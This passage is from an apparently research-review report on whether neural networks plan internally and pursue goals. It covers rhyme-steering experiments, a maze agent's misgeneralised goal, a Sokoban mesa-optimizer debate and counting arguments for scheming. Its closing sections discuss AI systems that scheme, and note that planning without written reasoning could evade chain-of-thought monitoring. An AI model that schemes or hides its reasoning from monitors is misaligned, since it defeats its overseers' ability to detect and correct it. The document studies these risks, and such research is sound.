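| How the model finds its rhyme | Steering "brick" changes the rhyme | Steering the line break changes the rhyme | The words in between lead up to the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks back at "brick" when it needs the last word | Yes | No | No |
| Looks back at "brick" throughout the line | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copies the sound to the line break and uses it for the last word | Yes | Yes | No |
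| Copies the sound to the line break and uses it throughout the line | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four models change their rhyme when a researcher steers the representation at "brick", even the one in the top row, which improvises until the last word. For that model, steering has about the same effect as writing "lane" instead of "brick" in the prompt. The model still meets the condition for forward planning, because its representation at "brick" causes its choice of word several tokens later. Steering the line break shows where a model stores its rhyme. Covering the last word is the only test that separates models that use the rhyme throughout the line from those that use it at the end.

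### Steering the rhyme word

Maar and colleagues studied 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They chose ten groups of rhyming words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each, of which they used 85 to calculate steering vectors and 20 for testing. The vector for moving from one rhyme to another was

*v* = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

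They added it at a single token in a single layer, choosing the place where it worked best for each model and pair of rhymes, and sampled 50 second lines for each test line. In most models, the steered lines hit the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines hit the original one. The rate was much lower only in two small models that rhyme badly anyway, the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. (A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has had further training to follow requests.)

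Hanna and Ameisen found a weaker effect with a different tool, transcoder features that respond to particular sounds, such as a vowel or a final consonant. They collected 985 first lines of couplets. At the end of each line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3, then added the features of a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. For comparison, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymes only about 60% of the time without steering.

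Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They then used activation patching, copying the activations at that word from one prompt's run into the other's. When they copied all layers, Qwen3 14B rhymed its line with the word the activations came from in 63% of cases, and Gemma-3-12B did so in 90%. Copying in zeros, or activations from a sentence about the weather, had almost no effect.

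The three groups agree that changing what a model represents at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, at least in models above a few billion parameters. But a model that improvises would give the same result, and Hanna and Ameisen found evidence that Qwen-3 largely improvises. As the second line nears its end, features for "near the end of a line" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model gets the rhyme sound. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, models above the smallest size rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Suppressing the features cut rhyming to below 20% on couplets that the same models had always rhymed.

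### Steering the line break

Ma and Rui first trained linear probes to predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. They compared these with probes on the first word of the second line, since a model that had prepared its rhyme in advance should have more information about it at the break. The gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest models showed a clear gap. As a control, they probed ordinary text for the token eight positions ahead, the average distance from the line break to the rhyme. Those predictions were no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the couplet probes picked up information that ordinary text doesn't provide.

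Patching gave different results. The table shows how often a model adopted the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activations of all layers at one token.

| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

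In Gemma-3-27B the effect moves from the rhyme word to the line break during the forward pass. Copying a single layer at the rhyme word works well in the early layers but stops working at around layer 30. Copying at the line break starts working at about the same layer and peaks at 63% in layer 33. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui therefore repeated the experiment with steering vectors from 1,000 prompts, and steering in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Steering the line break still had no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama-3 70B, so size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B is different.

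The researchers also looked for the parts of the network that copy the rhyme to the line break. Replacing one attention head at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly the line break attends to the rhyme word. Replacing the output of the top five together produced the other rhyme in 46% of cases. In a stricter version, they changed only what these heads take from the rhyme word. This produced the other rhyme in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the peak effect of overwriting everything at the line break. Replacing randomly chosen heads never changed the rhyme. The five heads are in layers 28 and 30, just before the effect moves from the rhyme word to the line break.

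Maar and colleagues also steered the line break and found a strong effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B. The two groups used different methods but agree that Gemma3 27B uses the line break and that Qwen3 32B, a model of similar size, does not. But Gemma3 27B still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break alone or to the rhyme word alone. It failed when they blocked both.

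These results show where the rhyme information is, but not whether a model plans. Qwen3 32B could belong in either of the table's top two rows, since both describe models that read the rhyme word directly and ignore the line break. Ma and Rui scored only the last word of each line, and their prompts already contained the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the words a model writes lead up to its rhyme.

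### Covering the last word

Maar and colleagues ran this test on all 23 models. They removed the first line and the last word, had the model fill the gap, and counted how often it chose a word with the intended rhyme. They estimated the chance rate by counting how often words from that rhyme group turned up in lines written for other rhymes, so that a group of very common words such as "night" and "light" gained no advantage. Every model beat chance. Lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led up to the original one. Steering changes the rhyme but not the topic of the first line, so the model can't have guessed the ending from the topic alone.

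Hanna and Ameisen reached the opposite conclusion for Qwen-3 with a similar comparison. They took the words the model wrote with and without steering, removed the last word from each version, and had the steered model finish both. If steering had led the model to choose earlier words that set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered words. The rates were about the same, even though steering did change the earlier words. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, it changed them more than random sampling does.

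Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the groups ran their tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and went on steering while the model chose its ending, which pushed the model directly towards the new rhyme whatever the words in between were. Such a push can hide a modest difference between two sets of words, but it can't have hidden a large one, because the steered model reached the new rhyme less than half of the time. The steering methods also differ. One uses the average difference between two groups of lines, which captures everything that separates them, while Hanna and Ameisen's rule for picking out sound features missed some of the relevant ones by their own account.

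The length of the plan may matter more. A test that covers only the last word will flag any line whose last few words form a phrase. "Bathed in golden" leads up to "light" even if the model chose "golden" two words before the end and had not planned an ending before then. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this short-range planning. In some of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the". They also steered with such features on the openings of children's stories, where the model had no reason to plan a rhyme, and sometimes got fitting phrases such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". At best, about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, made sense, and had adapted the preceding words to it.

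Maar and colleagues' analysis of Gemma2 9B supports the same conclusion. They traced its rhyme planning to two attention heads that read the rhyme word and the line break. In the four couplets they examined, copying the steered outputs of these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect predictions only at certain tokens, mostly near the end of the second line.

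The evidence thus better supports planning for the last phrase of a line than planning for the whole line. Researchers could distinguish the two by covering the last four words instead of one and checking whether the remaining words still make the intended rhyme more likely than chance. Some of the advantage should remain if the model plans the whole line, but none if it plans only the closing phrase.

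A model could also plan a sound without planning a word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models to end a line in either "night" or "light". Steering moved the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between different rhymes did. These models seem to store the sound they need and leave much of the choice of word until later, unlike Haiku, which has features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the line begins.

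### Planning one word ahead

Models plan more reliably when the planned word is only one or two tokens away. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", for models to complete with "a" or "an" and a noun. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the more common answer, while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

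The small models fail even when they can work out the answer. In a parallel task with sentences about animals leaving a group, they correctly calculated that one dog was left but didn't use that number to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

To test whether the planned noun causes the choice of article, the researchers found features for the noun that were already active at the word "is". Setting these features to zero made the model choose "an" less often, and multiplying them by five made it choose "an" more often. Multiplying random features didn't make it choose "an" more often. Neither change to the noun features had much effect when the noun takes "a", which the model chooses by default. The interventions also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

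Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, through simple association, which would explain the result without planning. When they strengthened the noun features while holding all other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features, including ones that promote "an" itself. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, but that is unlikely to explain "is 1 dog left", where the model also plans.

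The ability is uneven across languages. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no Qwen-3 model chose "la" in more than about 60% of cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features. In Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, swapping the planned noun's features changed the measure word as intended in up to 52% of cases. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's view that planning develops task by task.

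Maar and colleagues tested the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. They used pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", wrote questions that suggest one noun, and steered the model towards the other at the end of the question. In every model, steering shifted the article towards the one that fits the other noun, which the model had not yet written. Their prompts began with two worked examples, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane", which may help small models that would otherwise always write "a".

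They also tried counting questions with Gemma3 27B, such as how many keys are left if there were seven and four got lost. The answer begins "Now there", and the model normally continues "are 3". When the researchers steered towards an answer of 1, the model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they instead typed "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1". Steering therefore changed the number as well as the verb, as expected if the model plans the number and picks the verb to match.

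But this example isn't typical. Over all test questions with the answer 3, steering changed the verb in only 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. There seem to have been ten such questions, so the keys question alone could account for nearly all the verb changes. Steering in the other direction, from 1 to 3, changed the verb in 52.8% of cases and never changed the number. If a planned number determined the verb, the two should have changed together more often.

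### Code and stories

Researchers have also looked for planning outside poetry, in code and prose. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a strict rule to separate planning from improvisation. A feature counts as a plan for a later token if it promotes that token, and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

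By this rule, Gemma-2-2B improvises on the carrot couplet that Anthropic gave to Haiku. It completes the line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features that promote "habit" matter only at the last word. Among 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves, the researchers found 13 in which it plans and 11 in which it improvises. The other 36 were inconclusive. One of the planning cases is sorting a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the index 1. The feature for "1" is active before the model writes the comma that leads to the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

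Another case shows how this rule can go wrong. For a function that computes tetrahedral numbers, the researchers trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. That word seems to come before the words that name what the function should find, and a language model's activations at one word can't depend on later words. If so, the feature at "find" can't be a plan for that formula. Suppressing a feature strongly enough to derail the program shows that the program depends on the feature, but not that the feature represents a plan.

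Planning is hard to establish in prose because a model may contain information about its answer without having planned it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models write stories, trained probes on the prompt to predict features of the coming text, and counted successful prediction as planning. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on 1,000 story openings, asking models to add one sentence that introduces a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, close to the original result.

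They then copied the activations at that token, in every layer, from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in less than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The sentences also gave no sign that the model was preparing for a particular animal. One describes a "small, curious fox", but both adjectives would suit a cat or a mouse just as well.

The patching result is a reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of planning, but it doesn't rule out a plan. The story's opening sentence was still in the prompt, so the model could attend to it when choosing the animal, just as Qwen3 models attend to the rhyme word again after a change at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a plan spread over several places would survive their intervention. The lack of any preparation in the wording is better evidence that the model did little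 planning.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* takes yet another approach and avoids probes. The researchers compress groups of activations into a small set of codes, then measure how much the code *a* for one group reveals about the code *b* for another, using mutual information:

*I* = sum over all pairs (*a*, *b*) of *p*(*a*, *b*) × log( *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)) )

With two equally likely codes, the mutual information is 1 bit if the two groups always share the same code and 0 if their codes are unrelated. The researchers compare these values within one experiment and don't treat them as a direct measure of planning.

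Besides the planning horizon, they studied whether a model keeps information about correct continuations that it doesn't write. It does, and how much it keeps depends on the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model. This is the closest thing in this literature to a test of whether a model represents alternatives, but it doesn't show that the model compares them. After reading a description of the six-room maze with all doors open, a model could store only the list of doors. That list would still carry information about both routes to the exit, even though the model had worked out neither route.

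### Does training reward planning?

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that training on existing text does little to encourage backward planning, because the model always continues from the correct text, even after a wrong prediction. They suspect that reinforcement learning may encourage it more. The first idea comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024).

The evidence on how training affects planning is indirect so far. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, training a model to predict several tokens at once instead of one made it only modestly less short-sighted. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhyme better and score higher on their planning measures than base models do. The Gemma-2-2B study points in the same direction. Its base model solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model improvises, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned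 model plans. If the six failures were spread at random across the 24 tasks, all six would be planning tasks only about 1% of the time. The planning tasks may be harder, though, and the base model also planned on many of them, sometimes for the wrong token or for two tokens at once.

Hanna and Ameisen's comparison gives the idea less support. Their base models chose "an" correctly more often than the instruction-tuned versions but were worse at choosing "is". They attribute this to the text used in each stage of training, since ordinary prose is full of articles while instruction tuning concentrates on mathematics. Instruction tuning changes many things at once, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

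A direct test would train two copies of one base model to write couplets, one on finished poems and the other by reinforcement learning on its own couplets, with reward for lines that rhyme and make sense. Training would stop once both rhymed equally well, because better rhyming goes along with higher scores on every planning measure Maar and colleagues tried. Researchers would then hide the last few words of each copy's lines. If a model learns to plan from its own mistakes, the copy trained by reinforcement learning should write lines that start leading up to the rhyme earlier.

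## Do any of these networks pursue a goal?

The Sokoban network plans a route, abandons it when it leads into a wall, and follows another. It could do this without representing a goal. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about networks with an objective of their own, so arguments that build on their work need evidence of such an objective as well as evidence of planning.

The six-room maze shows what a separate goal would look like. The program with the map stores the exit in one place. If someone changes that entry to room C, the program heads for C from every room. The program with the table has no such entry, and all six of its stored moves would have to change. Goal-directed search in this sense has four requirements:

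1. The network represents the goal apart from the route to it.
2. Changing that representation redirects the whole plan.
3. The network chooses between routes by how well they serve the goal.
4. The same goal guides its behaviour in different situations.

The first and third come close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. The second checks that the network uses the goal. Without the fourth, knowing the goal wouldn't help predict what the network does next.

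### A maze agent trained to reach cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked directly for a goal in an agent that other researchers had trained, by reward alone, to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the maze as input. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned about the same reward. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes walked past it towards the corner.

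Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent weighing the length of a detour should care only about steps, so this one seems to respond to cheese that looks close.

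A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. In 11 of them, the high values follow the cheese. To check this, the researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes and looked at whether the agent's most likely move at the split changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, along with some other information.

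The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768 at that layer, to a high value. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probabilities *p* that the agent gives to each of the *n* moves on the direct path to a square and calculated

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

which is a typical probability per move. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The gap is larger than it looks, because the probabilities multiply. At 0.647 per move, the agent follows a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it does so 2.6% of the time. Some of the score owes nothing to the edit, since the agent tends towards the top right anyway, and squares far from that path were harder to target. Putting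 real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

Another experiment suggests that the channels record where the cheese is rather than how strongly the agent pursues it. Mini and colleagues took the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the difference had no effect, although it should have had one if the difference represented how strongly the agent pursues the cheese.

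### The four requirements, network by network

The cheese agent represents its destination separately from the route, and editing that representation often redirects the agent. But its destination changes with the layout of the maze, and Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several context-dependent goals. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square, and the experiments can't show how the agent would choose between two routes. The table compares the agent with the main networks from earlier sections.

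| Requirement | Leela (chess) | Sokoban network | Cheese agent | Claude 3.5 Haiku (rhymes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal separate from route | Partly: a separate output estimates the chance of winning | Partly: some channels mark targets, but one set of numbers serves as both route and score | Yes, for the cheese's position | Yes: a feature for the last word |
| Changing the goal redirects the plan | Not tested | Not tested: researchers edited routes, not targets | Often, but not to every square | Usually changes the ending, sometimes the words before it |
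| Routes chosen by how well they serve the goal | Little evidence: it can reject a move that its own evaluation prefers | Partly: blocked routes fade and the strongest wins | Can't be tested in these mazes | No evidence |
| Same goal across situations | Within chess, though a bias towards safe play can override a winning line | Across Sokoban levels | No | No: the word matters for one line |

None of the four networks meets every requirement. Leela's estimate of its winning chances doesn't determine its moves, as the forgotten puzzles showed, even though chess looks like the easiest case because every game has the same aim.

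The planned rhyme word comes closest to a goal stored in one place, but it is a very small one. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features for planned words seem to represent those words in general, not only when the model is planning. A "rabbit" feature works as a target in one couplet because of where it is active and which parts of the network use it. It doesn't represent a goal the model pursues across texts.

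### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim more for their Sokoban network. The abstract of the 2026 version of their paper is cautious, but in the discussion they write that the work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers (networks that search according to an objective of their own) exist. They don't count an earlier candidate, transformers that in effect fit a regression line to the examples in their input, because fitting a line isn't agentic behaviour.

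The claim by Taufeeque and colleagues depends on what they call a learned value function. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and a Q function estimates how much will follow from taking a particular action in that situation. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the values in the path channels, which hold the network's routes, resemble a Q function. A high value for "box right" on a square would then mean that pushing a box right from there is a good idea. Targets raise these values, obstacles lower them, and the network picks the strongest direction on each square.

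A Q function that matched the training reward would also give longer routes lower values. In training, this network lost 0.1 points for every step (ten times the penalty Guez and colleagues used), so a route of 13 pushes should rate at least 0.6 points below a route of seven. The path channels don't rate routes lower for being longer, which is consistent with the experiment where the network chose a 13-square route over one of seven.

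The network usually favours shorter routes, without measuring their length, because they connect sooner. If every route grows by one square from each end in each round, a gap of six squares closes in three rounds and a gap of 12 in six. By the time the longer route connects, the shorter one has already suppressed it at the box.

The network has a separate output that estimates total future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would reflect the step penalty, but the output is used in training and doesn't select moves. The weights that make the strongest direction win had formed their pattern after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, and later training strengthened them without changing that pattern. Once timing favoured short routes, learning to count steps as well would probably have helped the network little.

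This network could reasonably be called a mesa-optimizer. It builds more than one candidate route, weakens those that fail and acts on the one that remains, without having been programmed to do so. Its selection criterion also differs from the reward used to train it, which is the kind of gap Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, though Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference benign.

The argument against a goal is that a mismatch with the training reward shows a different objective only if the network has an objective at all. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective that the system represents explicitly and uses to score its options. In the path channels, the network uses the same number to propose a push and to rate it, and no one has found a separate quantity, such as how many boxes will end up on targets, that it uses to check a whole plan. A simpler description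 is that the network connects boxes to targets and takes the first strong connection. Its kernels start routes at targets because their fixed weights respond to how targets look in the input.

Taufeeque and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied one network design in one game, and that some of the network's choices between plans don't depend on which plan is better.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that training by reward alone produced a limited search for routes. If any internal choice between candidates by a numerical score counts as optimization, the network is a mesa-optimizer. But that loose definition leaves out the separate objective that made the idea worrying.

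A better test would use levels with red and blue targets and a marker that shows which colour earns reward. Partway through a level, researchers would edit only the trained network's record of the marker. If the network stores its goal separately, all the boxes' routes should switch to targets of the other colour. If they don't, the colour may be built into the way each route starts.

### Goal slots and counting arguments

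In many arguments about AI risk, training produces a system that pursues a goal by planning, and the goal is one nobody intended. The most worrying version is scheming, in which a system behaves well during training because it plans to pursue a different goal later.

One argument for expecting scheming relies on counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, and no strong reason to expect Ys, we will probably get Xs. AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith applied this to goals in *Scheming AIs*. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any goal, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them.

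Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums out of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. The functions that get those 992 right and most of the others wrong vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly, yet trained networks do generalise. We can infer little from counting possible functions unless we know which ones training favours.

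They also dispute the argument's assumption that an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, a view they call goal realism. They think training is unlikely to produce such a slot because keeping an engine ready for every possible goal is inefficient, and a network does better by specialising. In their view, an AI learns many heuristics that different situations trigger, and people describe the resulting behaviour as having a goal.

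Even a system with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it in any broad sense. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many operating plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than blackmail managers to prevent lawsuits. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

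The networks in this report mostly fit Belrose and Pope's view that a trained network doesn't store its goal in a separate slot. In the Sokoban network, the goal is built into the procedure for drawing routes. The cheese agent's switching between the cheese and the corner looks like the result of heuristics that different maze layouts trigger. Researchers can edit part of the cheese agent as if it were a goal slot, but that part holds a position in the maze, and editing it works only some of the time.

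The same agent is a problem for another of their claims. They argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that such systems are aligned in every sense that matters in practice. The cheese agent behaved well in every kind of maze it trained on, but in new kinds of maze it walked competently to the wrong place, even though it had no goal slot. So a system that isn't a mesa-optimizer can still cause harm through a habit that training never separated from the intended behaviour. Such a habit may also be easier to fix than a mesa-optimizer. One reader of the essay pointed to a similar agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of a video-game level instead of collecting the coin there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected this.

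### Replies to Belrose and Pope

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith replied that he relies on a looser version of the counting argument. He compares it to guessing where Bob went to dinner in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should give Chinese food a substantial probability. Learning that Bob recently went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses doesn't clearly change that. Carlsmith admits that the argument isn't rigorous. He adds that the essay leaves out two other arguments for scheming, which depend on the path that training takes.

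Steven Byrnes, another commenter, objected that counting correctly does predict generalisation, because simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones. By the same reasoning, simple goals would correspond to more settings too, and the simplest goal need not be a good one. His argument assumes a system able to scheme, and he agrees that agents like the coin collector are far from having that ability.

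Matthew Barnett, who also finds the counting argument weak, thinks 0.1% is far too confident. He argues that the data and rewards companies use might favour systems that scheme, and that people will deliberately build AIs with goals in the ordinary sense. Belrose replied that she and Pope never meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals, and that they argued against goal realism only to rule out one way of defending the counting argument.

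Carlsmith's version starts from a very capable model that understands its own training and already pursues some goal. The experiments on chess, Sokoban and mazes are relevant to whether training produces such a model, but they provide almost no evidence about which goal it would have. So far they give little support to the assumption that ordinary training yields a single goal that governs everything a network does. But none of these networks was trained on the long and varied tasks Carlsmith has in mind, and Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks to favour learned search.

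### From small networks to the large models of 2026

Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have induced scheming in models and caught it by reading the models' written reasoning. A model that could plan without writing anything down might avoid this kind of monitoring. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but planning ability grew with model size, so they recommend monitoring it as models grow.

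The largest model traced has 14 billion parameters, 4,000 times as many as the cheese agent, and the leading models of 2026 differ from both in training and size. Since planning increased with scale in Qwen-3, its absence in small models is weak evidence that large ones lack it. Positive results carry over to large models somewhat better because they show what training can produce. But the Sokoban mechanism relies on a grid-shaped memory that language models don't have, so language models probably don't contain the same kernels.

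A model that reasons at length in writing before answering can keep its goal in the text, as an instruction separate from the plan. If the user replaces the instruction, the model can write a different plan. It can also list several options and compare them. Such a system could meet all four requirements through its text, whatever happens within a single forward pass. The limits that researchers found in single passes therefore affect how much these systems can plan without writing it down, but not what they can plan in text.

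Researchers would have to find a hidden goal in the activations, and their tools for this are still poor. Hanna and Ameisen traced planning back from single words that the model wrote, such as "an", but a hidden goal might never show up in a single word. They suggest finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion, and tracing back from that. Few studies have done this, and the tracing relies on transcoders, which are scarce for large open models.

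The cheese experiment could be adapted for larger models. Researchers could train a language model on tasks where two goals always coincide, such as making a program pass its tests and making it do what the user asked. They would then give it tasks where the two goals require different actions, and check which one it pursues and whether its written reasoning discloses this. If editing one representation switched the model from one goal to the other in tasks as different as programming and writing reports, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal than anything found in the networks above.
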